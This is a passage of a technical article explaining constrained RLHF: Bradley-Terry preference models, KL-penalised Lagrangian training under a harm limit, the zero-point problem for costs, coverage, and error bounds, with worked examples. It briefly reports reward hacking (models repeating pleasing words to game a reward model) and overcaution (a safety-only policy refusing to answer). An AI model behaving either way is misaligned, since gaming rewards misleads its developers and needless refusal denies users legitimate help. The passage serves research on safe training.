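# Online constrained RLHF: learning from preferences collected interactively under a safety constraint

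## Learning from comparisons under a limit on harm

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output. It suits tasks where people can recognise a good result more easily than they can specify one, and it became widely known through ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the basic procedure into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between responses and use them to fit a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. RLHF is now one part of "post-training", which turns a raw language model into a useful assistant and also includes reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check.

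A single score for what people prefer hides the conflict between being helpful and avoiding harm. A model that refuses every request is harmless but useless, while a thorough answer to a dangerous question may be both helpful and harmful. Constrained RLHF therefore uses two scores, a reward for helpfulness and a cost for harm, and trains the model to maximize reward while keeping its average cost below a limit. Developers can't observe either score directly, so they infer both from comparisons, usually by asking annotators separately which of two responses is more helpful and which is more harmful, as in *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023).

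In online learning, people compare responses that the model writes during training, whereas in offline learning all the comparisons are collected before training begins. The new comparisons can provide information missing from the earlier data, but people have to read whatever the partly trained model writes, including any harmful responses.

We write x for a prompt and y for a response. A policy π, here usually a language model, assigns a probability π(y|x) to each possible response to a prompt. The reference policy π_ref is the model from which training starts.

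### From choices to scores

Annotators supply choices and the training needs scores, so something has to connect the two. Nearly all of this literature uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y beats y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A response whose reward is 1 point higher wins 73% of the time, and one whose reward is 5 points higher wins 99.3%. The formula for harm replaces the reward r with the cost c, and "beats" then means that the annotator picks y as the more harmful response.

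Developers estimate the scores by maximum likelihood, which means finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable. To do this, they minimise the sum of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all comparisons in the dataset. If annotators compare one pair of responses 100 times and the first wins 73 times, the best estimate of the gap between the two scores is log(73/27), or about 1. Real datasets rarely repeat a pair, so developers use a neural network to compute the score from the text and rely on it to generalise from the judged pairs to new responses.

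The model's formula uses only differences between scores, so comparisons alone cannot locate the zero point on the harm scale that a limit needs. Wei, Guo and colleagues (2025) note in *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* that complex and diverse preferences can also violate the formula. They develop a second method that constrains the probability of being judged more harmful and needs no underlying scores.

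### Why a near-certain comparison teaches little

The logistic curve is steep in the middle and almost flat at the ends. Its slope at a gap of z is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), which equals 0.25 when the two responses are equally good and about 0.007 when the gap is 5. Where the curve is flat, gaps of very different sizes produce almost the same choice probabilities.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* that the error in the reward is roughly the error in the preference probability divided by the slope. If a learner knows the probability to within a tenth of a percentage point, it knows the reward gap to within 0.004 when two responses are equally good, but only to within about 0.15 when the gap is 5. Estimating a single gap with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 400 comparisons when the true gap is 0 and about 15,000 when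 it is 5. In a thousand comparisons of a pair with a gap of 5, the worse response wins about seven times, and those seven results provide nearly all the information about the size of the gap.

This minimum slope appears in almost every guarantee in the field. If all scores lie between −B and B, no gap exceeds 2B, so the slope is at least 1/(2 + e^(2B) + e^(−2B)). Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, divide by this quantity when they bound the error of their estimated scores. It shrinks exponentially as the range of scores widens, from about 0.007 when the largest gap is 5 to about 0.00005 when it is 10. According to Chen and colleagues, this is why every earlier bound on the number of samples that online RLHF needs under the Bradley–Terry model grew exponentially with the reward range. They think the problem is real, not just an artefact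 of loose proofs, at least for algorithms that keep comparing the current model's responses with those of a much weaker model.

### The KL penalty

Choosing the policy with the highest average fitted reward works badly. The fitted reward is reliable only for responses like those in the data, and strong optimisation will find responses that it wrongly scores highly. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of models that repeat pleasing but irrelevant words to get a high reward. It adds that a policy trained only to maximise a "safety reward" tends to avoid answering at all.

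The usual remedy is a charge for moving away from the reference policy. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, written KL(π‖π_ref), is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the responses that π gives. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as π favours responses that the reference policy seldom gives. Training then maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref),

where E is the average over prompts and over the policy's own responses, and the KL term is likewise averaged over prompts. The weight β sets the exchange rate between reward and distance. A large β keeps the model close to where it started; a small one lets it chase the reward. The penalty also keeps the best policy random: it spreads its probability over many responses and does not always give the single top-scoring one.

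### Adding the limit

Constrained RLHF keeps this objective and adds one condition:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref), subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ 0.

Setting the limit at 0 doesn't restrict the developer, who can allow an average cost of τ by subtracting τ from every cost. The second score also doesn't have to measure harm. Latham and Moharrami use the same mathematics to secure a minimum average benefit for a protected group while the model serves its main users.

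The standard way to handle the condition is to put a price on cost. The price is a Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ 0, the amount of reward that the learner gives up for each unit of cost, and the constrained problem becomes a two-sided one:

L(π, λ) = E[r(x, y) − λ · c(x, y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref).

The policy maximizes L, and the multiplier λ minimizes it. If the policy breaks the limit, its average cost is positive, so λ rises because a higher λ lowers L. If the average cost is below the limit, λ falls. At the solution, either λ is 0 or the average cost is exactly at the limit.

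For any fixed λ, the best policy has a simple formula. Take a single prompt and write s(y) = r(y) − λc(y) for the combined score. Define a candidate policy

π_λ(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(s(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives s(y) = β log(π_λ(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this for s in the Lagrangian cancels the reference policy and leaves

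L(π, λ) = β log Z − β · KL(π‖π_λ).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π_λ, so π_λ is the best policy. Training multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by exp((r − λc)/β), then rescales. This reduces the search over all possible policies to a search over one number, λ.

This reduction is exact when the learner can choose any probability distribution over responses. A neural network can only approximate π_λ, and Z sums over every possible response, which is infeasible for free-form text.

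### Room to spare

The Lagrange multiplier method relies on the Slater condition, which requires at least one policy to have an average cost strictly below the limit of 0. This is usually a mild assumption for a language model. The policy doesn't need to earn much reward, so a very cautious model will often satisfy the condition.

The condition does two jobs. It guarantees that the priced problem and the original problem have the same optimal value, a property called strong duality. It also keeps the price finite. Let f(π) be the reward minus the KL charge, let π* be the best permitted policy, and let π̄ be a cautious policy with average cost −ξ. At the correct price λ*, no policy has a higher Lagrangian than π*, whose own Lagrangian is f(π*). Hence f(π*) ≥ f(π̄) + λ*ξ, and so

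λ* ≤ (f(π*) − f(π̄)) / ξ.

The upper bound on λ is lower when the cautious policy has more slack. Wei and colleagues assume that the learner knows a number at least as large as this ratio, and they keep λ below twice that number during training. Latham and Moharrami show how to test the condition with data. Their test finds the lowest estimated cost among the responses to each prompt and averages these estimates over the prompts. If the average plus a margin for error is below 0, the condition holds with high probability.

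### A worked example

Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) illustrate all of this in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* with a toy problem that has one prompt and two possible responses. They state the constraint as a second reward that must stay above 0. Reversing that reward's sign turns it into a cost.

| | Reward | Cost | Probability under the reference policy |
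|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Response B | 0 | −0.3 | 0.7 |

The KL weight β is 0.05. If the policy gives A with probability p, its average reward is p and its average cost is 0.7p − 0.3(1 − p) = p − 0.3. The limit therefore allows A at most 30% of the time.

Without the limit, the learner would give A almost always. Moving from the reference policy to "always A" gains 0.7 in reward, and the KL charge is only 0.05 × log(1/0.3), or 0.06. With a price on cost, the closed-form solution gives the odds of A against B as

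p/(1 − p) = (0.3/0.7) · exp((1 − λ)/0.05),

because A leads B by 1 in reward and also by 1 in cost. The limit binds, so p must equal 0.3. That happens only when the exponential equals 1, which means λ = 1. At that price the extra harm of A exactly cancels its extra helpfulness, and the best permitted policy is the reference policy itself.

| Multiplier λ | Probability of A | Average reward | Average cost |
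|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | almost 1 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| 1.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.25 |

Because β is small, a multiplier that is 10% too low more than doubles the probability of A, and one that is 10% too high nearly eliminates it. With β = 0.5, a multiplier of 0.9 would give A with probability 0.34, barely above the limit. Finding the right multiplier by trial and error, from noisy estimates of harm, is therefore much harder with the smaller β.

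The Slater condition holds because a policy that always gives B has an average cost of −0.3. Its KL penalty is 0.05 × log(1/0.7), about 0.018, so the Lagrange multiplier is at most (0.3 + 0.018)/0.3, or about 1.06, and this bound is nearly tight.

### An average is a weak promise

The best permitted policy in the example gives a response with positive cost three times in ten. It satisfies the constraint because the harmless responses offset the harmful ones in the average. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". It also happens across prompts. In their illustration, a model answers one prompt at a cost of −10 and another at a cost of 5, so the average of −2.5 is within the limit even though the second answer is unsafe.

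Their experiments suggest that the problem also occurs in practice. They started from a model whose average harm score was already below the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training with the limit on the average did not make the model safer, because it already met that limit. Training that penalised each unsafe response reduced the number of unsafe responses.

Dai and colleagues began with the stronger condition, c(x, y) ≤ 0 for every response, but replaced it with a condition on the average cost because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee safety for every possible response. Peng and colleagues handle the stronger condition by replacing each cost with max(c, 0), so that safe responses cannot offset unsafe ones. But the average of max(c, 0) can never be negative, so no policy can satisfy the constraint with slack, and the Slater condition fails.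 No finite multiplier then enforces the constraint exactly. In the example, with this new cost and a multiplier of 2, the policy still gives A about once in 7,000 responses, which may be good enough in practice but does not meet the stronger condition.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) mentions two later alternatives to a limit on average cost. HC-RLHF provides a high-confidence safety guarantee, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs. Most of the theory still limits the average, so its guarantees hold only on average. Latham and Moharrami state that their guarantee does not cover individual prompts or responses, and that it no longer holds if the mix of prompts changes.

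### Offline and online, step by step

The constrained problem is the same in both settings. They differ in where the comparisons come from.

| Step | Offline | Online |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write responses | The reference policy writes two responses to each of N prompts | In each of K rounds, policies based on the data so far write two responses to each new prompt |
| 2. Judge them | Annotators mark the more helpful and the more harmful response in each pair | Annotators answer the same two questions, and the new pairs join the dataset |
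| 3. Fit the scores | Once | Again in every round, on the larger dataset |
| 4. Compute the policy | Solve the constrained problem with the fitted scores | Update the policy and the multiplier, then return to step 1 |
| 5. Finish | Output the policy | After K rounds, output the last policy or a mixture of all of them |

The offline column follows Latham and Moharrami. The weak point of the offline approach is coverage, or how well the fixed comparisons determine the scores of the responses the trained policy would give. The online column combines different methods. In the standard protocol, as Chen and colleagues describe it, the current policy generates both responses. Their own algorithm takes only the first from the current policy and the second from a separate sampling policy, which it updates at intervals. Wei and colleagues pair one response from the current policy with one from a fixed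 baseline policy. They also ask annotators whether a response is harmful, use the yes-or-no answers to update the multiplier, and fit the policy directly to the comparisons without training separate reward and cost models.

Real projects often mix the two. Xiong and colleagues report that the developers of Claude and Llama 2 typically repeated the cycle about once a week. The Llama 2 team began with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and kept them in the mixture throughout.

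Unlike an offline learner, an online learner must choose which responses people compare. Xiong and colleagues call the choice of the two policies used to sample these responses the main technical challenge. The simplest method is to sample from the current model and rely on its randomness, which Chen and colleagues call passive exploration. Annotators will then almost never see a good response if the model is very unlikely to give it. Deliberate exploration looks for responses whose scores are still uncertain, but it can also waste effort. A pair with an obvious winner falls on the flat part of the logistic curve, where a comparison gives little information about the scores.

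A separate question is whether exploration must itself obey the limit on harm. In the two-response example, the only informative comparison is A against B. Each such comparison shows an annotator both responses, and their average harm of 0.2 is over the limit. A learner that draws both responses independently from the best permitted policy stays within the limit on average, but 58% of its pairs contain the same response twice and provide no information. It also has to know the 30% figure in advance, which depends on the harms it is trying to learn.

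A developer may accept harmful drafts when only trained annotators read them, but not when the public does. Theory can cover either case, but with different guarantees. The online guarantee of Wei and colleagues covers the final policy, which is an equal mixture of the policies from all K rounds. The mixture's average cost is the average over the rounds, so a round 0.2 below the limit offsets a round 0.2 above it, even though people have already read the responses from the round that exceeded the limit.

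## Setting an absolute limit when comparisons show only differences

Suppose that annotators compare every pair of responses so often that the developer knows each choice probability almost exactly. The developer still can't tell whether a policy meets the limit. Take any function b(x) of the prompt and add it to the cost of every response to that prompt. The gap between two responses stays the same, because

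[c(x, y) + b(x)] − [c(x, y′) + b(x)] = c(x, y) − c(x, y′),

and the Bradley–Terry model uses nothing but the gap. The average cost, however, rises by the average of b(x). An absolute threshold therefore needs a scale whose zero point someone has fixed by other means, as Latham and Moharrami point out.

In the two-response example, A has a cost of 0.7 and B a cost of −0.3. The table adds various constants to both.

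| Constant added | Cost of A | Cost of B | Chance that annotators pick A as more harmful | Largest share of A within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.7 | 0.0 | −1.0 | 73% | 100% |
| −0.2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 73% | 50% |
| 0 | 0.7 | −0.3 | 73% | 30% |
| +0.2 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 73% | 10% |
| +0.5 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 73% | no policy meets the limit |

For a fixed multiplier λ, the constant doesn't affect the best policy, because it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. But it does affect the choice of λ. Meeting the limit takes a λ of about 0.96 in the second row and 1.07 in the fourth. A model can learn from comparisons which responses are more harmful, but not how large λ must be to meet the limit.

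Setting a limit on the average requires only one missing number, the average of b(x) over the prompts, which can change when the mix of prompts changes. Setting a limit on each response would require b(x) for every prompt.

Because fitted cost models output definite numbers, it is easy to overlook that comparisons don't determine where zero lies. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, fit a cost model to comparisons alone and treat any cost above 0 as harmful. Their method, HC-RLHF, uses held-out prompts to compute an upper confidence bound on the policy's average cost and returns the policy only if the bound is at most 0. This test controls the risk that a small sample hides a high average score, but it can't establish that 0 is the right dividing line. A cost model with 5 added to every score would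 fit the comparisons just as well, and a policy that passed under one version could fail under the other. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading such a raw score as an absolute value.

### Asking whether a response is harmful

The most direct remedy is a second question. For Safe RLHF, crowdworkers marked each response as safe or unsafe before ranking the responses, and a response counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. Wei and colleagues model the answer as

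P(annotator marks y as harmful) = σ(c(x, y)).

A cost of 0 now means that annotators would mark the response as harmful half the time. In the example, they mark A as harmful 67% of the time. They would do so 50% of the time if the first row of the table were true and 77% if the last row were, so enough labels make it possible to tell the rows apart.

Dai and colleagues fit their cost model to both kinds of answer at once. For each pair they minimise

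−log σ(c(y₁) − c(y₂)) − log σ(s₁c(y₁)) − log σ(s₂c(y₂)),

where y₁ is the more harmful response and s is +1 for a response marked harmful and −1 for one marked safe. The labels fix the zero point and the comparisons add finer distinctions. Both proved useful. When Dai and colleagues took the cost from a safety classifier alone, training reduced harm much less. Without the labels they could not update the multiplier and had to fall back on a fixed weight.

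General preference votes cannot replace a question about harm. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) analyses 5,168 comparisons by clinicians and finds that, depending on the safety criterion, 39% to 46% of votes went to an answer that the same clinician rated no safer than the other. In most of these cases the clinician rated the two answers equally safe, so votes seldom went to the answer rated less safe. On harmlessness, for example, the chosen answer was strictly worse in only 4% of cases.

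A developer also has to estimate the cost of each response before averaging, because the overall share of flagged responses doesn't determine the average cost. If one response in six has a cost of 5 and the rest have a cost of −1, the average cost is exactly 0, yet annotators flag only 39% of the responses. The estimate for each response is c = log(q/(1 − q)), where q is the share of annotators who flag it, so each response needs several labels. In every round of one simulation, Wei and colleagues drew 32 labels for each of 128 responses, or 4,096 labels. With a single label, q is 0 or 1 and the formula gives an infinite cost, so they cap the estimate at the largest cost they allow.

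In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) object that comparisons can outweigh labels when a cost model learns from both. Five responses to a prompt form ten pairs but have only five labels, and in their counterexample this imbalance pushes a safe response's score above 0 because the response is slightly more harmful than other safe ones. But the loss above includes the labels of both responses in every pair, so ten pairs contribute twenty label terms. If the scores can move freely and the rankings agree with the labels, minimising that loss never leaves a safe response with a score above 0.

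Real cost models do make such mistakes, whatever the cause. Pandit and colleagues report that the Safe RLHF model gave an unsafe score to a reply that told a novelist to have a character call a locksmith, which they attribute to the model's sensitivity to keywords. Their own cost model, trained only on harm labels, agreed with human judgements about 92% of the time. Human evaluators preferred the policy trained with this cost model in about 60% of comparisons, but that policy also used a different penalty, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

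### An imagined response on the limit

Liu, Kline and Wei (2026), in *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collect yes-or-no judgements of whole trajectories, such as conversations of varying length. They point out that such a judgement is equivalent to a comparison. The annotator compares the trajectory τ with an imagined trajectory τ₀ that lies exactly on the limit. They state the limit as a minimum level of harmlessness. With the cost defined as the shortfall below that minimum, c(τ₀) = 0 and

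P(annotator judges τ harmful) = σ_c(c(τ) − c(τ₀)) = σ_c(c(τ)).

Here σ_c is a link function, a curve that turns a score into a probability. Dai and colleagues had already interpreted their labels this way for single responses. Nobody has to write the imagined item, but annotators must all imagine the same one, and it must match the developer's limit.

An annotator who tolerates slightly more harm may imagine a response with a cost of 0.2. The labels then follow σ(c − 0.2), and the learner allows A 50% of the time instead of 30%, as in the second row of the table. More labels from the same annotator make the estimate more precise but don't correct this error.

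Such differences are likely in practice. Crowdworkers in the Safe RLHF project agreed with one another on safety only 66.53% of the time. Written rules also differ between projects. Pandit and colleagues, for instance, label any content that could assist wrongdoing as unsafe, whatever the user's purpose.

Random labeling errors do less damage than systematic ones. If annotators flip 10% of their labels at random, the learner in the example still allows A about 30% of the time, because the errors on the two responses nearly cancel. If annotators miss a fifth of the harm but never flag any falsely, the learner allows A 83% of the time, and the true average cost is 0.53, well above the limit.

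### When the link function is wrong

Liu and colleagues allow curves other than the logistic, but they assume that the learner knows the curve. It must rise steadily, pass through one half at 0, and have an inverse that magnifies errors by no more than a fixed factor. Two curves that meet these conditions can lead to different conclusions from the same data. Suppose annotators flag one response in ten 99% of the time and the others 38%. Under the logistic curve, the average cost is +0.02, just over the limit. Under the cumulative normal curve, another common choice, it is −0.04, and the policy passes. Both curves place the same responses above 0, but they weight the extreme one differently.

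When annotators answer both questions, their answers can be checked against each other. If the logistic model is right for both, flag rates of 67% and 43% imply that annotators will pick A as the more harmful response 73% of the time. If the observed share is very different, at least one of the two formulas is wrong.

The noise may also vary from response to response. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, give each response a mean score and a spread that represents disagreement among annotators. Comparisons then can't determine the zero point or the unit of the scale. Adding a yes-or-no label at a single threshold isn't enough to determine both, because with a normal curve a 69% flag rate fits both a cost of 0.5 with a spread of 1 and a cost of 5 with a spread of 10.

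Fang and colleagues prove that labels at two thresholds are enough. If annotators also judged whether the response exceeded a cost of 1, they would say yes 31% of the time in the first case and 66% in the second. In their experiments, however, reward models and language-model judges provided the threshold labels, and the labels were for general quality, so it is still unknown how reliably people could apply two thresholds for harm.

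### Limits relative to the reference policy

A developer can avoid the zero point altogether by requiring the trained policy to be less harmful than the reference policy by a margin m:

E_π[c(x, y)] ≤ E_π_ref[c(x, y)] − m.

Both policies answer the same prompts, so b(x) adds the same amount to each side and cancels, as Latham and Moharrami note. (Measuring every score against the best available item would also cancel it.) *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) had already adopted this kind of limit, partly because b(x) cancels. Annotators only have to make comparisons, and their personal thresholds for calling something harmful no longer matter, but the developer still needs the right link function to turn choices into cost differences.

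A limit set relative to the reference does not guarantee that the absolute limit is met, though, because a policy can improve on a harmful reference and still be harmful. In the example, the reference gives A 30% of the time and has an average cost of 0, so a margin of 0 reproduces the absolute limit. If the reference gave A 70% of the time, its average cost would be 0.4. A margin of 0.1 would then allow a policy to give A 60% of the time, with an average cost of 0.3, which is above the absolute limit of 0.

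Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, which gave harmful responses to 53.08% of their evaluation prompts, many of which they had chosen to provoke harm. Requiring the new model only to be no worse on average would have been a weak constraint. If the required margin of improvement is too large, however, no policy may be able to meet it. In the original example, even "always B" improves on the reference by only 0.3.

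Huang and colleagues show how to convert between the two kinds of limit. Setting m equal to the reference policy's average cost gives the absolute limit of 0. A developer could therefore use harm labels once, to measure the reference policy, and rely on comparisons after that. Any error in that measurement would shift the limit by the same amount.

### Limiting how often a response looks worse

Relative limits on cost still assume that a cost score exists. Wei and colleagues drop that assumption in general constrained preference optimization (GCPO). They define

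a_c(x, y) = the average, over responses y′ from π_ref, of P(annotator judges y more harmful than y′),

and define a_r in the same way for helpfulness. GCPO then solves

maximise E_π[a_r(x, y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref), subject to E_π[a_c(x, y)] ≤ κ.

The limit κ is a probability. If annotators split ties evenly, the reference policy scores one half against itself, so a κ below 0.5 requires a policy to improve on the reference. Wei and colleagues use 0.45 in their simulation. In the two-response example, a_c is 0.66 for A and 0.43 for B. A κ of 0.5 therefore allows A up to 30% of the time, and a κ of 0.45 allows it up to about 8%. No policy can meet a κ below 0.43.

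GCPO needs no link function, and it works even when preferences are cyclic, with annotators judging A worse than B, B worse than C and C worse than A. Estimation is also simpler than with harm labels, because the share of comparisons in which annotators judge the policy's response worse directly estimates the constrained quantity. With 256 comparisons, the number Wei and colleagues use per round, the standard error is about 0.03.

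However, GCPO ignores the size of the harm. Once annotators are nearly certain that a response is worse than the reference's, a_c is close to 1 and can barely rise, so an insult and instructions for a poison may count almost equally. Like every relative limit, GCPO's also depends on how safe the reference policy is. If the reference policy is often harmful, a policy whose responses are judged more harmful in 45% of comparisons may still give many harmful responses.

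### Fresh labels on the current policy's responses

All these limits apply to the trained policy's responses, but offline labels were collected on responses from an earlier policy. PD-DPO, Wei and colleagues' offline algorithm for the limit on average cost, corrects for this by weighting each labelled response by π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). The correction works poorly when the new policy favours responses that the reference policy rarely gave.

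Suppose the reference policy gives A only 1% of the time and the new policy gives it 30% of the time, so that the new policy's average cost is exactly 0. A sample of 100 responses from the reference policy has a 37% chance of containing no A. In that case the weighted estimate of the new policy's cost is −0.21, even if every label is correct, and the policy looks safe by a wide margin. A sample of 100 responses from the new policy would contain about 30 copies of A.

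Online collection makes that second sample possible. In every round, Wei and colleagues collect fresh harm labels for the limit on average cost. For GCPO (in the algorithm O-PD-IPO), they collect fresh comparisons with new responses from the reference policy. They need no weights, which removes one source of error from the multiplier's updates. But fresh labels can't correct a lenient standard. If annotators misplace the zero point in the same way in every round, the learner will settle on the wrong limit.

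## What a fixed dataset can guarantee

An offline learner has N comparisons and can't ask for more. If these comparisons determine the scores well enough, a policy computed from the fitted scores will nearly meet the limit and earn nearly as much reward as the best permitted policy. Latham and Moharrami work out how near it comes on both counts. An online method has to do better than this to justify asking people to read new responses.

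### Coverage

The theory describes each response by d numbers, its features φ(x, y), and assumes that reward and cost are weighted sums of these features, so a judgement about one response can carry over to another. For a language model, the features usually come from the network with its last layer removed. Fitting a score means estimating d weights. A comparison of y with y′ gives information only about the features in which they differ, Δ = φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′). The average of ΔΔᵀ over all the pairs is the covariance of feature differences, Σ, which measures coverage.

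The two-response example needs only one feature, which is 1 for A and 0 for B, so Σ is a single number, the share of pairs that contain both responses. If the reference policy gives A 30% of the time and draws the two responses in each pair independently, that share is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42%. The table shows how many pairs a developer must collect to estimate the cost gap of 1 with a standard error of 0.1.

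| Probability of A under the reference policy | Share of pairs that compare A with B | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 42% | 1,200 |
| 5% | 9.5% | 5,400 |
| 1% | 2% | 26,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 255,000 |

With several features, each eigenvalue of Σ measures how much the compared responses differ along one combination of features. Suppose half of the pairs differ in tone, one pair in a hundred differs in whether a response contains dangerous instructions, and the two differences are unrelated. The eigenvalues are then 0.5 and 0.01, so the developer needs about 50 times as many comparisons to learn the weight on dangerous instructions as precisely as the weight on tone.

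The smallest eigenvalue, s, belongs to the combination of features that the data test least. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, bound the error of the fitted weights as measured by Σ. Latham and Moharrami turn this into a bound on the scores. With probability at least 1 − δ, and once N is large enough for the dataset's own covariance to be close to Σ, no fitted score is wrong by more than about

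ε = (C/γ) · √((d + log(1/δ)) / (N · s)),

where C is a constant and γ is the minimum slope of the logistic curve. If s is 0, some combination of features never varies within a pair, and no number of comparisons will reveal its weight.

Coverage can be poor even when the reference policy gives every response some probability, because s can still be tiny. If the feature vectors have length 1 and the reference policy draws the two responses independently, s is at most 2/d, or 0.0026 for 768 features. The error bound then grows at least in proportion to d, although its formula has an explicit factor of only √d.

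A bound for a single policy can be much tighter than one that holds for every response. Latham and Moharrami also bound the error in a policy's average cost using only the average features of its responses. The estimated average cost of a policy that mostly gives well-tested responses can therefore be reliable even if the scores of some other responses are very uncertain.

### From two sets of judgements to one multiplier

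In Latham and Moharrami's setting, two groups of annotators judge the same pairs. The developer fits the reward to one group's choices and the cost to the other's. The two groups' judgments of a pair may depend on each other in any way, because the analysis bounds the errors in the reward and the cost separately and adds the probabilities that each bound fails. The developer must already have fixed the zero point of the cost.

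For any multiplier λ, the closed-form solution gives the best policy under the fitted scores. Its Lagrangian is

g(λ) = β · E[log Z_λ(x)],

where Z_λ(x) is the rescaling factor Z for prompt x. This "dual function" is convex, and its slope at λ is minus the policy's average fitted cost. Raising λ therefore never raises the average cost. The cost falls at a rate equal to its variance under the policy, averaged over prompts and divided by β.

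The basic algorithm starts at λ = 0 and stops at once if that policy meets the limit. Otherwise it repeats the update

λ ← λ + (average fitted cost) / L

The method updates λ T times, with a step size set by L, an upper bound on the curvature of g. Steps this short never overshoot, so λ approaches the right value from below. In the two-response example with exact scores, L is 5, and eight steps take λ from 0 to 0.998, where the policy gives A 31% of the time.

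Let ε_r and ε_c be the largest errors in the fitted reward and cost, and let R be an upper bound on the multiplier. With probability at least 1 − δ, the final policy satisfies

average cost ≤ ε_c + L·R/(T + 1),

lost reward ≤ min(2ε_r, ε_r²/(2β)) + R·ε_c.

Lost reward is how far a policy's reward, after the KL penalty, falls below that of the best permitted policy. In the first bound, the term with T comes from stopping the search early and shrinks with more computation. The term ε_c comes from the data and remains however long the search runs. The second bound contains no T because stopping early leaves the penalty on harm too low, which doesn't reduce the reward. A policy that breaks the limit can get a higher reward than the best permitted one, so a small lost reward means little unless the violation is also small.

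Both bounds assume the developer can compute exact averages over prompts and responses, which is realistic only for a known set of prompts with a short list of candidate responses.

### Tightening the limit

Suppose the learner in the two-response example estimates A's cost at 0.6 instead of 0.7 and gets everything else right. A policy that gives A with probability p then appears to have an average cost of 0.6p − 0.3(1 − p) = 0.9p − 0.3, so the learner allows A up to 33.3% of the time. At that rate, the true average cost is 0.333 − 0.3 = 0.033, which is over the limit of 0.

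The conservative variant guards against this by subtracting the error bound from the limit. If every fitted cost is known to be within 0.1 of the true cost, the variant requires an average fitted cost of at most −0.1. It then allows A only 22.2% of the time, and the true average cost is −0.078.

| Estimated cost of A | Limit on average fitted cost | Share of A | True average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
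| 0.7 (correct) | 0 | 30.0% | 0.000 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 33.3% | +0.033 |
| 0.6 | −0.1 | 22.2% | −0.078 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 27.3% | −0.027 |
| 0.8 | −0.1 | 18.2% | −0.118 |

The learner can't tell whether it has underestimated or overestimated the cost, so it has to tighten the limit in both cases. If it has overestimated, it gives up reward unnecessarily. Even in the third row, tightening by 0.03 would have been enough, because the error affects only A and the policy gives A less than a third of the time.

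To find λ, the conservative algorithm of Latham and Moharrami keeps two values, one whose policy breaks the tightened limit and one whose policy meets it. It tests the midpoint, replaces one of the two values with it, and repeats. At the end it returns the policy for the higher value, which meets the tightened limit and therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true one. The lost reward is at most

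min(2ε_r, ε_r²/(2β)) + 2R·ε_c + L·R²/2^T.

Each test halves the last term. The term 2R·ε_c is the loss accepted in exchange for certainty, and it is twice what the basic algorithm may lose through errors in the cost. In the third row of the table, the final multiplier is 1.13. Using it in place of R gives a maximum loss of about 0.23, compared with an actual loss of 0.08.

Sometimes no policy meets the tightened limit. In the example, "always B" has a cost of −0.3, so if the error bound is above 0.3, no policy qualifies, and the algorithm stops and reports that it has certified none. This can't happen if some policy's true average cost is more than 2ε_c below the limit.

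Tightening is a form of pessimism because the learner assumes the highest costs that the data allow. Zhu and colleagues show that pessimism can matter for the reward as well. They study a learner that has no KL penalty and always picks the response with the highest fitted reward. For any number of comparisons N, there are problems where its average reward is at least 0.1 below the best possible, because it can pick a response that the data barely cover. If the learner marks down rarely compared responses, this gap shrinks like 1/√N.

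### Why errors in cost do more damage

In the basic bound, the reward error enters as a square and the cost error does not. The KL penalty explains the square. Leave the limit aside, and let π* be the truly best policy, π̂ the policy that is best under the fitted reward, and D the KL divergence of π* from π̂. Under the fitted reward, π̂ beats π* by exactly β·D. Under the true reward, π* can still come out ahead, but only if the errors favour π̂, and errors of at most ε_r can change the comparison by no more than ε_r·√(2D), by a standard result called Pinsker's inequality. Hence

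lost reward ≤ ε_r·√(2D) − β·D ≤ ε_r²/(2β),

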